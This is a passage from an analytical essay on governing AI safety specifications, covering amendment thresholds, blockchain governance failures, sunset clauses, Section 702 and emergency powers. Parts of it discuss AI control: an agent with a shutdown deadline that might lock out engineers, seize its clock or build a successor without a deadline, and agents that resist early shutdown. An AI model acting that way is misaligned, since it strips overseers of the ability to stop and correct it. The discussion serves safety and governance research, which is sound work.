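A natural answer to the problem of nine signatories is to set different thresholds for different rules, since a mistake about one rule may do far more harm than a mistake about another. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, works through the example of an office building where separate AI agents represent the electricity grid, the building's operator and the tenants, and a checking system must approve every command before it reaches the equipment.

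In summer the building normally stays between 21 and 26 degrees. The tenants' agent may agree to one extra degree in exchange for payment, and the system only has to log the agent's consent. A higher-level rule forbids any occupied room from exceeding 28 degrees. Changing that limit requires notice, consent from every class of party and a human signature. The stricter procedure protects people who were not part of the bargain, including those who tolerate heat badly.

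One afternoon the grid's agent offers money for using less power. The operator's agent proposes a plan that would probably let the top floor warm to 27.5 degrees. The checking system's forecasts have a margin of error of one degree, so it might reach 28.5 degrees there, and the system rejects the plan. A revised plan cools the building in advance and saves less power. Its worst case is 27.9 degrees, and the system accepts it less than a minute after the original request.

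The example also shows how someone might get round the higher rule without amending it. If the operator could cut the stated margin of error to 0.4 degrees, the first plan's worst case would fall to 27.9 degrees, within the 28-degree limit. Ghoroghi therefore wants the margins, model versions and calibration dates to be open to inspection and every amendment to be logged, because entrenchment offers little protection if somebody can secretly alter the enforcement software. The paper is a research agenda, and no building yet works this way. It also leaves open how to decide which rules belong on which level. In the licence gate, a list of names may matter more than anything else in the specification, even though it looks like an ordinary setting.

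Davidad's Open Agency Architecture includes a version-control system for people's preferences, modelled on the tools programmers use to track changes to software. A parallel system for the world model would record who made each edit, which stakeholders reviewed it, where some people deferred to others and where they agreed to disagree. This record could reveal capture that a list of signatures would not, such as when seven bodies approve a change but five of them have merely deferred to the deployer.

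A record of changes doesn't settle who may make them. As an alternative to a weighted vote, davidad suggested that stakeholders could use any procedure that a weighted majority of them prefers to majority vote. This would let them choose a better rule than the designer could think of, but it would also let a bare majority remove a minority's protections at the start.

### A simulated assembly with bad-faith members

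*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written constitution for a national AI model, such as one for Denmark, that would record disagreements in its text. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee would decide. If people still disagreed in good faith after discussion, the committee would mark the provision as contested and print the minority's version beside the majority's, with equal standing. Later committees would have an alternative ready to adopt, and outsiders could see whether the same group kept losing.

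Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process to find out how many bad-faith citizens it could withstand. Each run had 1,000 citizens, who made 20 proposals a round for 100 rounds. The 50-seat committee was made up of 25 of the model's developers and 25 citizens chosen at random. Honest members recognised a harmful proposal 85 percent of the time, while bad-faith members voted for one 95 percent of the time. A run counted as a success if at least 90 percent of the provisions in the final text were harmless.

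The process succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs as long as bad-faith citizens proposing harmful rules made up no more than 55 percent of the population. The limit was 80 percent when bad-faith citizens instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. Average results can be misleading, because with 60 percent of citizens proposing harmful rules, the typical run ended with 98 percent of provisions harmless, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

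Flooding produced deadlock instead of capture. On average across all levels of bad faith, it left 2,737 items waiting for the committee, and only 40 percent of harmless proposals got into the text. The committee could handle 20 items a round, so it ended with 465 items waiting even when there were no bad actors. An amendment procedure can fail simply because its members run out of time, and an attacker using AI could write plausible proposals far faster than a committee could read them.

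The simulation's main assumption is that no developer ever acts in bad faith. If all 25 citizen members are malicious and all 25 developers are honest, a harmful proposal gets on average

0.95 × 25 + 0.15 × 25 = 27.5 votes

and needs only 25 to pass. With an honest citizen or two in place of malicious ones the total drops quickly, which is why the process copes with so many bad citizens. When Beltoft and colleagues gave developers three quarters of the seats, the harm almost disappeared. When developers had a quarter or fewer and at least 75 percent of citizens were malicious, typically none of the text was harmless.

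These results do not justify giving developers most of the seats. The calculation would be exactly the same if the 25 developers were malicious and the 25 citizens honest. The results show how much a block of trustworthy members is worth, but not that developers are trustworthy, which is the main point in dispute for a system whose deployer might misuse it. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving so many seats for developers would reduce citizens' real power.

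### Amendments on blockchains

People have already tried several of these arrangements with real money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that holds and pays out funds by fixed rules. On Ethereum, a blockchain platform known for such programs, nobody can edit a contract's code after publishing it. Developers work around this by publishing a front contract that passes requests to a second contract, which they can replace with a new version. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) points out that the person who published the contract often controls the replacement, so users cannot be sure an upgrade will benefit them.

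Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Specification is Law*, built a prototype that uses proof to limit the power to upgrade a smart contract. The developer writes a formal specification when creating the contract, and it can never change. Only that developer can propose an upgrade, and a trusted service installs it only after a verifier has shown that the new code meets the original specification. The researchers tried the method on code from 12 public projects and found real errors, usually in a few seconds. It would have blocked the first four of one project's 30 versions.

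A permanent specification has no amendment procedure to capture, but nobody can correct it either. One of the errors that Antonino and colleagues report is in Uniswap, a currency exchange. When a user authorises a program to spend the largest amount the system can represent, Uniswap's code does not reduce the allowance after each payment. The specification requires a reduction, so the verifier rejects the code. But many developers deliberately treat the largest amount as "no limit" because it saves fees. If the specification were permanent, its original author's view on this question would bind every later user. Antonino and colleagues treat validating the specification as a separate problem.

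Ethereum had no formal amendment procedure in 2016, when an attacker took ether (its currency) worth about $53 million from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code sent money before recording the payment, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. Some users argued that the code was the agreement and the attacker had broken no rule. Others wanted to change Ethereum's own software to return the money.

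Developers consulted an informal, non-binding online vote weighted by how much ether each voter held. Roughly 87 percent of the votes favoured returning the money, but they came from holders of only about 5 percent of all ether. The change took effect on 20 July 2016 for most users, who had installed the new software. The rest kept running the old version, which survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. The community corrected a disaster within five weeks because it could step outside the rules, and those who objected could keep the old rules.

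Tezos, a blockchain launched in 2018, was designed to make such splits unnecessary. Participants who validate transactions, called "bakers", vote on changes to its software, and the network installs approved changes automatically. Each baker's votes are proportional to the coins it holds or represents for others. A proposal must win two votes over two months or more, and each time at least 80 percent of the yes and no votes must be yes. Turnout must also reach a minimum, now set between 20 and 70 percent, which rises and falls with past turnout so that apathy does not make amendment impossible.

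Turnout exceeded 80 percent in the 2019 votes on the first Tezos upgrade, far above turnout in the Ethereum poll. Tezos has since been amended more than 15 times. In 2023 bakers rejected one proposal, called Oxford, and later adopted a revised version. This is the best evidence from blockchains that a demanding procedure need not end in deadlock. However, turnout is high partly because bakers vote with other people's coins, which means the votes reflect far fewer separate decisions than the percentage suggests. And if turnout were at the 20 percent minimum and nobody abstained, holders of 16 percent of the voting weight could pass a change.

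The takeover of Beanstalk, a lending project on Ethereum, shows that a high voting threshold can fail when votes are for sale. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a two-thirds vote pass a proposal immediately if it had been public for a day. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, approved a proposal to empty the project's funds, and repaid the loans, all within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

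The attacker did not need to persuade or bribe any members. It was as if one event had captured seven of the nine signatories at once. Counting only votes held before the proposal appeared would have made the loan useless. The one-day notice might also have helped if someone had read the proposal closely and had the power to stop it.

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, combined slow and fast procedures differently. Changing its constitution required at least 37 days, a majority, and a turnout of 4.5 percent of voting tokens. In an emergency, a 12-member security council could act immediately if nine members agreed. An attacker cannot borrow those nine votes, but the members could be bribed or could all trust the same faulty advice.

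### People who never joined

Everyone who lost money in The DAO or Beanstalk had chosen to put it there. A Tezos user who dislikes an upgrade can sell, and Ethereum's dissenters continued on their own copy of the ledger. Being able to leave limits what a majority can do, since a blockchain that mistreats its users loses them and their money. A worldwide gate would offer no such exit, and the people who live with the consequences of AI might have no vote. The turnout figures are therefore little help in judging whether a procedure would be fair to them, because every signatory could vote and still ignore everyone else.

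A group can also end a deadlock by leaving. When Ethereum's users could not agree about The DAO, the ledger split in two, each side got the version it wanted, and both versions still exist. But two incompatible limits on AI training cannot both apply to the same chips. If one group kept a looser limit, the group that wanted the stricter one would still face the danger, so it would have a reason to stop the first group by force.

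These projects also show a kind of failure that people can recover from. The theft of $182 million from Beanstalk was a disaster for those who lost their savings, but the project reopened a few months later with new arrangements for approving upgrades. Its members could learn from the attack because they were still free to change the rules. Someone who captured a system that controlled the world's advanced chips could amend its rules to block any further changes.

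## Sunset provisions and time-limited systems

A sunset provision ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. It can remove a harmful mandate that nobody has the votes to amend, because the mandate's supporters must find the votes to renew it.

Suppose a council of 100 members needs 60 votes for any decision about the licence gate, and splits 50–50 over whether the deployer should keep its mandate. If the mandate is permanent, it stands, because its opponents are 10 votes short of ending it. With the same split, a mandate that is about to expire will lapse, because its supporters are 10 votes short of renewing it.

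If 60 of 100 members must agree to renew or repeal a mandate, an expiry date changes the result whenever 41 to 59 of them support the mandate. Under simple majority rule, it changes the result only in a tie. If seven of nine signatories must agree, it changes the result whenever three to six of them support the mandate. So the harder a specification is to amend, the wider the range of support in which an expiry date changes the result.

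In a 2007 article, *Temporary Legislation*, the law professor Jacob Gersen described this shift in terms of the effort lawmaking takes. A permanent law takes great effort to pass and very little to keep, whereas supporters of a temporary law have to repeat part of that effort at each renewal. Gersen thinks temporary laws particularly suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they first act and may be overreacting to a recent scare. By the expiry date they may have learned how large the danger is and whether the law reduces it. This reasoning applies to a safety specification written in the early years of powerful AI, as long as the deployer has to publish what it learns.

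### Three things that can expire

"The system expires in 2035" could mean that the AI policy stops, that the specification lapses, or that the deployer loses its authority to issue another one.

If the policy expires but the specification and certificate do not, the gate stops running at the end of 2035, and the deployer can start an identical one the next day. The expiry protects people from a faulty system that would otherwise run indefinitely, but it hardly limits the deployer.

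If the specification expires, the deployer has to get a new one through the amendment procedure. This is a check on the deployer if other people control that procedure. The gate must also contain the expiry date, or it will keep enforcing the specification after it has lost legal force.

If the deployer's authority expires, somebody else has to decide who runs the next system, if there is one. This kind of expiry limits the deployer most, but it is also the hardest to enforce, because the deployer still has its engineers and chips. Building the gate to reject the deployer's digital signature after the expiry date would partly solve this problem, but a deployer with physical control of the gate might still replace it.

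The designer must also choose what the gate does when its term ends. If it opens, anyone can train any model, and the danger may return. If it stays shut, all large training runs stop, and any signatory that benefits from a ban can get one by refusing to renew. A third possibility is a temporary fallback, such as keeping the existing limit T while suspending the deployer's power to change the list L. But a deployer that is comfortable with the fallback has little reason to negotiate a new mandate.

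### An AI policy with a deadline

The technical version of a sunset is the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis in davidad's 2022 post. According to this thesis, developers can set up reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, so that even a highly capable agent avoids lock-in. Davidad wrote that he was "pretty confident" of it. The founding coalition would choose the top-level policy's term, which he thought might be decades, by weighing the harm lock-in could do in that time against how long researchers need to solve alignment more fully.

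As Kolly and Segerie explain it, the reward would turn negative after the deadline unless the agent had stopped and moved smoothly into a shutdown state. This gives people a shutdown timer but not a shutdown button, because the agent might still resist attempts to stop it early.

A simple calculation shows why such an agent would want to stop on time. Let G be the most that any action could add to its reward for the task, and let the agent lose C × G if it fails to shut down by the deadline. If an action adds the full G but raises the chance of a late shutdown by q, the agent gains from it only if

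G > q × C × G, which means q < 1/C

With C at 1,000, the agent would never accept more than an extra 0.1 percentage point of risk of running late.

But the same large penalty can make the agent go too far to remove small doubts. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure its shutdown will succeed. With C at 1,000, removing the remaining doubt is worth 0.001 × 1,000 × G, or as much as the whole task. The agent might therefore build a second machine to make sure it stays off, or lock out the engineers who could restart it. It would also have a reason to control its clock. The specification would have to forbid all of this, along with building a successor that has no deadline.

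Davidad had offered time-bounded goals as a fail-safe in case a system locked the world into one narrow path. Collman, who had also questioned him about specifications, asked whether a time limit would remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards. A system with a 30-year horizon, for example, might have to store toxic waste and choose between containers that last 30 years and more expensive ones that last 300. It would have no reason to pay for the better containers, and its proof of safety would be valid either way.

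A specification can partly address this by also restricting the state of the world at the deadline, for example by requiring that no container be close to leaking. This resembles engineering designs in which a backup controller must always be able to return the system to safety. But whoever writes the condition has to predict what would be dangerous later, and predictions become less reliable further into the future. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, for example, doubling the number of steps cuts a 37 percent guarantee to 14 percent.

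The length of the term is hard to choose. Kolly and Segerie thought that decades could be too risky, and they describe far shorter limits, perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents under it. People could then restart everything if they disliked the result. With weekly limits, however, a coalition that wanted protection for 20 years would have to approve a restart about 1,040 times. If each restart had one chance in 1,000 of failing through error or a dispute, the coalition would have about a 35 percent chance of getting through all 20 years without a gap. With yearly restarts and the same failure rate, the chance would be 98 percent.

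Kolly and Segerie suggested testing the thesis with existing training methods, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a capable agent trained with a deadline stops caring about what happens after it. The nearest work, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, concerns a related property, having no preference about how long a run lasts. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to move around small grids, with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version where each repetition cuts the reward by a tenth, an agent that chose a long run ten times in a row would earn about 39 percent of the full reward the tenth time.

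The agents learned to choose between run lengths at random while still performing well within each run. This could be safer than a deadline in one way, because an agent that doesn't care how long it runs has no reason to resist an early shutdown. But it also has no reason to stop on a particular date, so people would still have to switch it off. Results from agents on small grids are also weak evidence about a system with worldwide powers.

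### Chips that need permission to keep running

Hardware could enforce a time limit regardless of the AI's goals. The flexHEG chips that Aarne and Petrie describe, for example, could stop working when their licence expires. A chip kept offline may be unable to track the date reliably, so a licence might instead permit a fixed number of operations. The chip's owner could then save unused operations for later, so the licence would have no fixed end date.

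Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a weekly licence for industrial AI hardware in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The hardware would run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, had all signed that week. He would exempt consumer devices, and would use the licence only if legal liability for harm proved too weak. The aim is to let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe.

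The same signature would work for every device, so the three bodies could not shut down one company's machines and leave another's running. Because the scheme has no list L, the deployer would not have its easiest way of favouring its friends.

The drawback is that the system shuts down if any one body doesn't sign. If each body fails to sign one week in 1,000 because of a dispute or a cyberattack, the three bodies have 156 chances to fail in a year, and the probability of at least one shutdown is about 14 percent. A one-month grace period would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also let a dangerous system run for an extra month.

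This kind of licence helps protect against dangerous AI because the machines stop unless someone renews it. It is less useful against a deployer that abuses a verified gate. The signatories could not withdraw the gate's computing power without also stopping hospitals' and universities' AI, and they might tolerate a good deal of abuse before doing that.

### A surveillance law that expired in 2026

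Legal sunsets show what people do as an expiry date approaches. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without a court order for each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners.

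Congress renewed the law seven times before it first lapsed. It extended the law for five years in 2012, six in 2018 and two in 2024, and also passed four short extensions, two of them in April 2026.

The renewals gave critics a regular opportunity to demand changes, and more bargaining power than they would have had under a permanent law. In 2024 the House of Representatives split 212–212 on whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans, so that proposal failed. Congress did adopt weaker limits on such searches. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had implemented these limits and made substantially fewer improper searches.

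In April 2026 the House voted for a three-year renewal, which stalled in the Senate. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a political loyalist who had worked in mortgage regulation, as temporary head of national intelligence, and Democratic support collapsed. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans and nearly all House Democrats voted against another short extension on 11 June. The law expired the next day. Congress had renewed the power for 14 years and let it lapse in a dispute over one appointment, so a lapse does not necessarily mean that legislators thought the power itself was bad.

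The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until their own end dates, and a special court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026. In 2008, the same court interpreted similar wording in an earlier, expired law as requiring companies to keep complying with existing orders.

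This long grace period weakened the pressure to reach an agreement. Before the lapse, the Speaker of the House had warned that roughly 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on the law. A month later, Roll Call found legislators in no hurry. Trump had meanwhile said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his unrelated election bill.

*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the law had still not been restored on 20 November 2026, but that collection could continue until 17 March 2027. Democrats had won control of the next Congress, which was likely to demand more privacy protection. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the old Congress left. Jim Himes,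 a senior Democrat who supports the law, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the new Congress to pass "a very different 702".

A deployer's allies could try to get a safety specification renewed by attaching the renewal to a measure nobody dares reject, or by holding the vote early, while friendly signatories are still in office. A rule could guard against both tactics by requiring a separate vote within a fixed period before expiry, but somebody would have to stop the signatories from waiving it.

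If Congress does nothing by March 2027, agencies will generally have to get a court order for each target. With this stricter fallback, Congress is no longer choosing between full powers and none. The administration may be able to get around the fallback, however. Shortly before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked it to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

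### Emergencies that presidents renew by notice

American emergency powers have a much shorter sunset, but it ends far fewer of them. Little explains in a history of these powers that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including a banking emergency from 1933. Congress ended them through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that an emergency under that law lapses after a year by default. But the president can renew it by publishing a notice.

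The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists what became of each emergency. The table counts the first 89 by their status in June 2026. Presidents declared these between November 1979 and July 2025.

| Status | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| Renewed and still running | 44 |
| Revoked or terminated | 33 |
| Left to lapse, or never renewed or terminated | 5 |
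| Neither renewal nor ending recorded | 7 |

Only five of the 89 emergencies ended, or seem to have ended, in the way the sunset was meant to end them. One was the swine flu emergency of 2009. Another, which protected money Russia earned by selling nuclear material, expired in 2013, but the president had already declared a new one with the same practical effect. The oldest emergency on the list, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from 1979, and the president renewed it again in November 2025.

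Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now effectively needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a veto (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Of the 33 emergencies formally ended, Congress ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, in 2023. Diamond also reports that in January 2026 the president renewed an energy emergency for a year without further explanation.

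Section 702 differs from an emergency mainly in who has to act to renew it. Renewing Section 702 took a majority in both houses and a president willing to sign, whereas one person can renew an emergency and also gets to use the powers. An expiry date would hardly constrain a deployer that could renew its own mandate by publishing a notice.

The comparison is rough, because most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, and there can be lasting reasons for sanctions. A president who renews sanctions on Iran every year may be right each time. But a high renewal rate doesn't show whether anyone seriously reconsidered the decision.

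### Reviews, lapses and a treaty that became permanent

Some legislatures try to make renewal a serious decision by requiring a review first. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took more time and money than legislators expected.

Texas kept its system, under which a state agency usually expires after 12 years unless the legislature renews it, and a commission reviews the agency beforehand. Since 1977 Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred around 50 more, though most of those it reviews survive, often with changes. Legislators can still use a renewal to bargain over other matters. In 2017 the board that licenses Texas doctors nearly expired because its renewal got caught up in a fight over unrelated bills,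 and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

The surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, show two other outcomes. Sixteen provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a person from one phone to another, lapsed in March 2020 after several renewals, though agencies could still use them in investigations that had already begun. A power enacted with a sunset can therefore become permanent, especially when legislators grow used to the power.

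Restrictions can expire as well as powers. A US federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in September 2004, ten years after it began. The House voted to bring it back in 2022, but the Senate did not pass the bill. While the ban was in force, a majority in one chamber could have kept it by blocking repeal, but after it expired, its supporters needed both chambers to agree. A rule that limits AI training could expire in the same way, so putting an expiry date on a prohibition needs more caution than putting one on a deployer's special powers.

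An expiry date can also protect the people who write a law. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the US government. The party in power set it to expire on 3 March 1801, the last full day of the presidential term, so that the opposition could not use it against them if it won the election. The opposition did win, and its leader, Jefferson, took office the next day. A deployer might accept a short term for the same reason, if it thinks a rival could later control the gate.

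The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, forbids other members to get nuclear weapons, and commits all members to negotiate disarmament. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a formal vote, since a majority already supported doing so.

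Members without nuclear weapons received promises in return, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests and support for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Countries signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. A second fixed term would have let members without nuclear weapons make renewal depend on progress. But every renewal conference would have carried some risk of collapse, and several countries might have started weapons programmes in case renewal failed.

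The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. A worldwide licence gate might have no such exit, so making its temporary mandate permanent would be a larger step than it was for the treaty. The specification could forbid permanence and allow only further fixed terms, but this rule would have to be harder to amend than the rest.

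### Effects that outlast the system

Expiry ends a power but does not reverse what was done under it. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border and used it to pay for a wall. President Biden ended the emergency in January 2021, but the finished sections of the wall remained.

In davidad's design, an AI meant to end the acute risk period would begin by building infrastructure on a planetary scale. If its policy stopped after 30 years, the sensors, factories and communication lines would still exist, and whoever had the passwords could use them for something else. The founding coalition could require the system to dismantle them before the deadline. But people might need the sensors to detect the next dangerous project, and they would have to decide who would control them.

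The data would also remain. Past versions of the US National Security Agency's rules generally let it keep messages collected under Section 702 for up to five years after the court's approval ended. If similar rules apply to the current approval, the agency could keep some messages until 2032, although the law that authorised their collection expired in 2026. A licence gate's deployer would have years of records about every large AI project, perhaps including its rivals' training methods. A specification can require the deployer to delete these records, but outsiders can't easily confirm that no copies survive, and engineers will remember some of what they saw.

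The hardest effect to undo may be that those who gave something up are left weaker. In return for assurances about its borders, Ukraine promised to stay non-nuclear and had transferred the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996. Russia broke that bargain when it seized Crimea in 2014, but Ukraine could not quickly regain an equivalent deterrent.

A similar gap could open between AI laboratories. Suppose two are equal when the gate starts, and only one gets a licence for large training runs. If that laboratory's methods improve as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate and it keeps them secret, then after five years the excluded laboratory will need 243 times as much computing power to train the same model. When the gate expires, the excluded laboratory will be legally free to do large training runs but unable to compete.

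The coalition could prevent some of this by requiring the licensed laboratory to share its methods, or by letting every member keep some idle computing capacity. Either measure would make it easier for members to leave, but also easier to restart a race. A short first term reduces the gap at the first renewal, but ten one-year terms leave an excluded laboratory as far behind as a single ten-year term. Gersen argues for temporary laws because they let people wait and decide when they know more. But a country that waits for better evidence about the gate may by then be too weak to refuse the next renewal.
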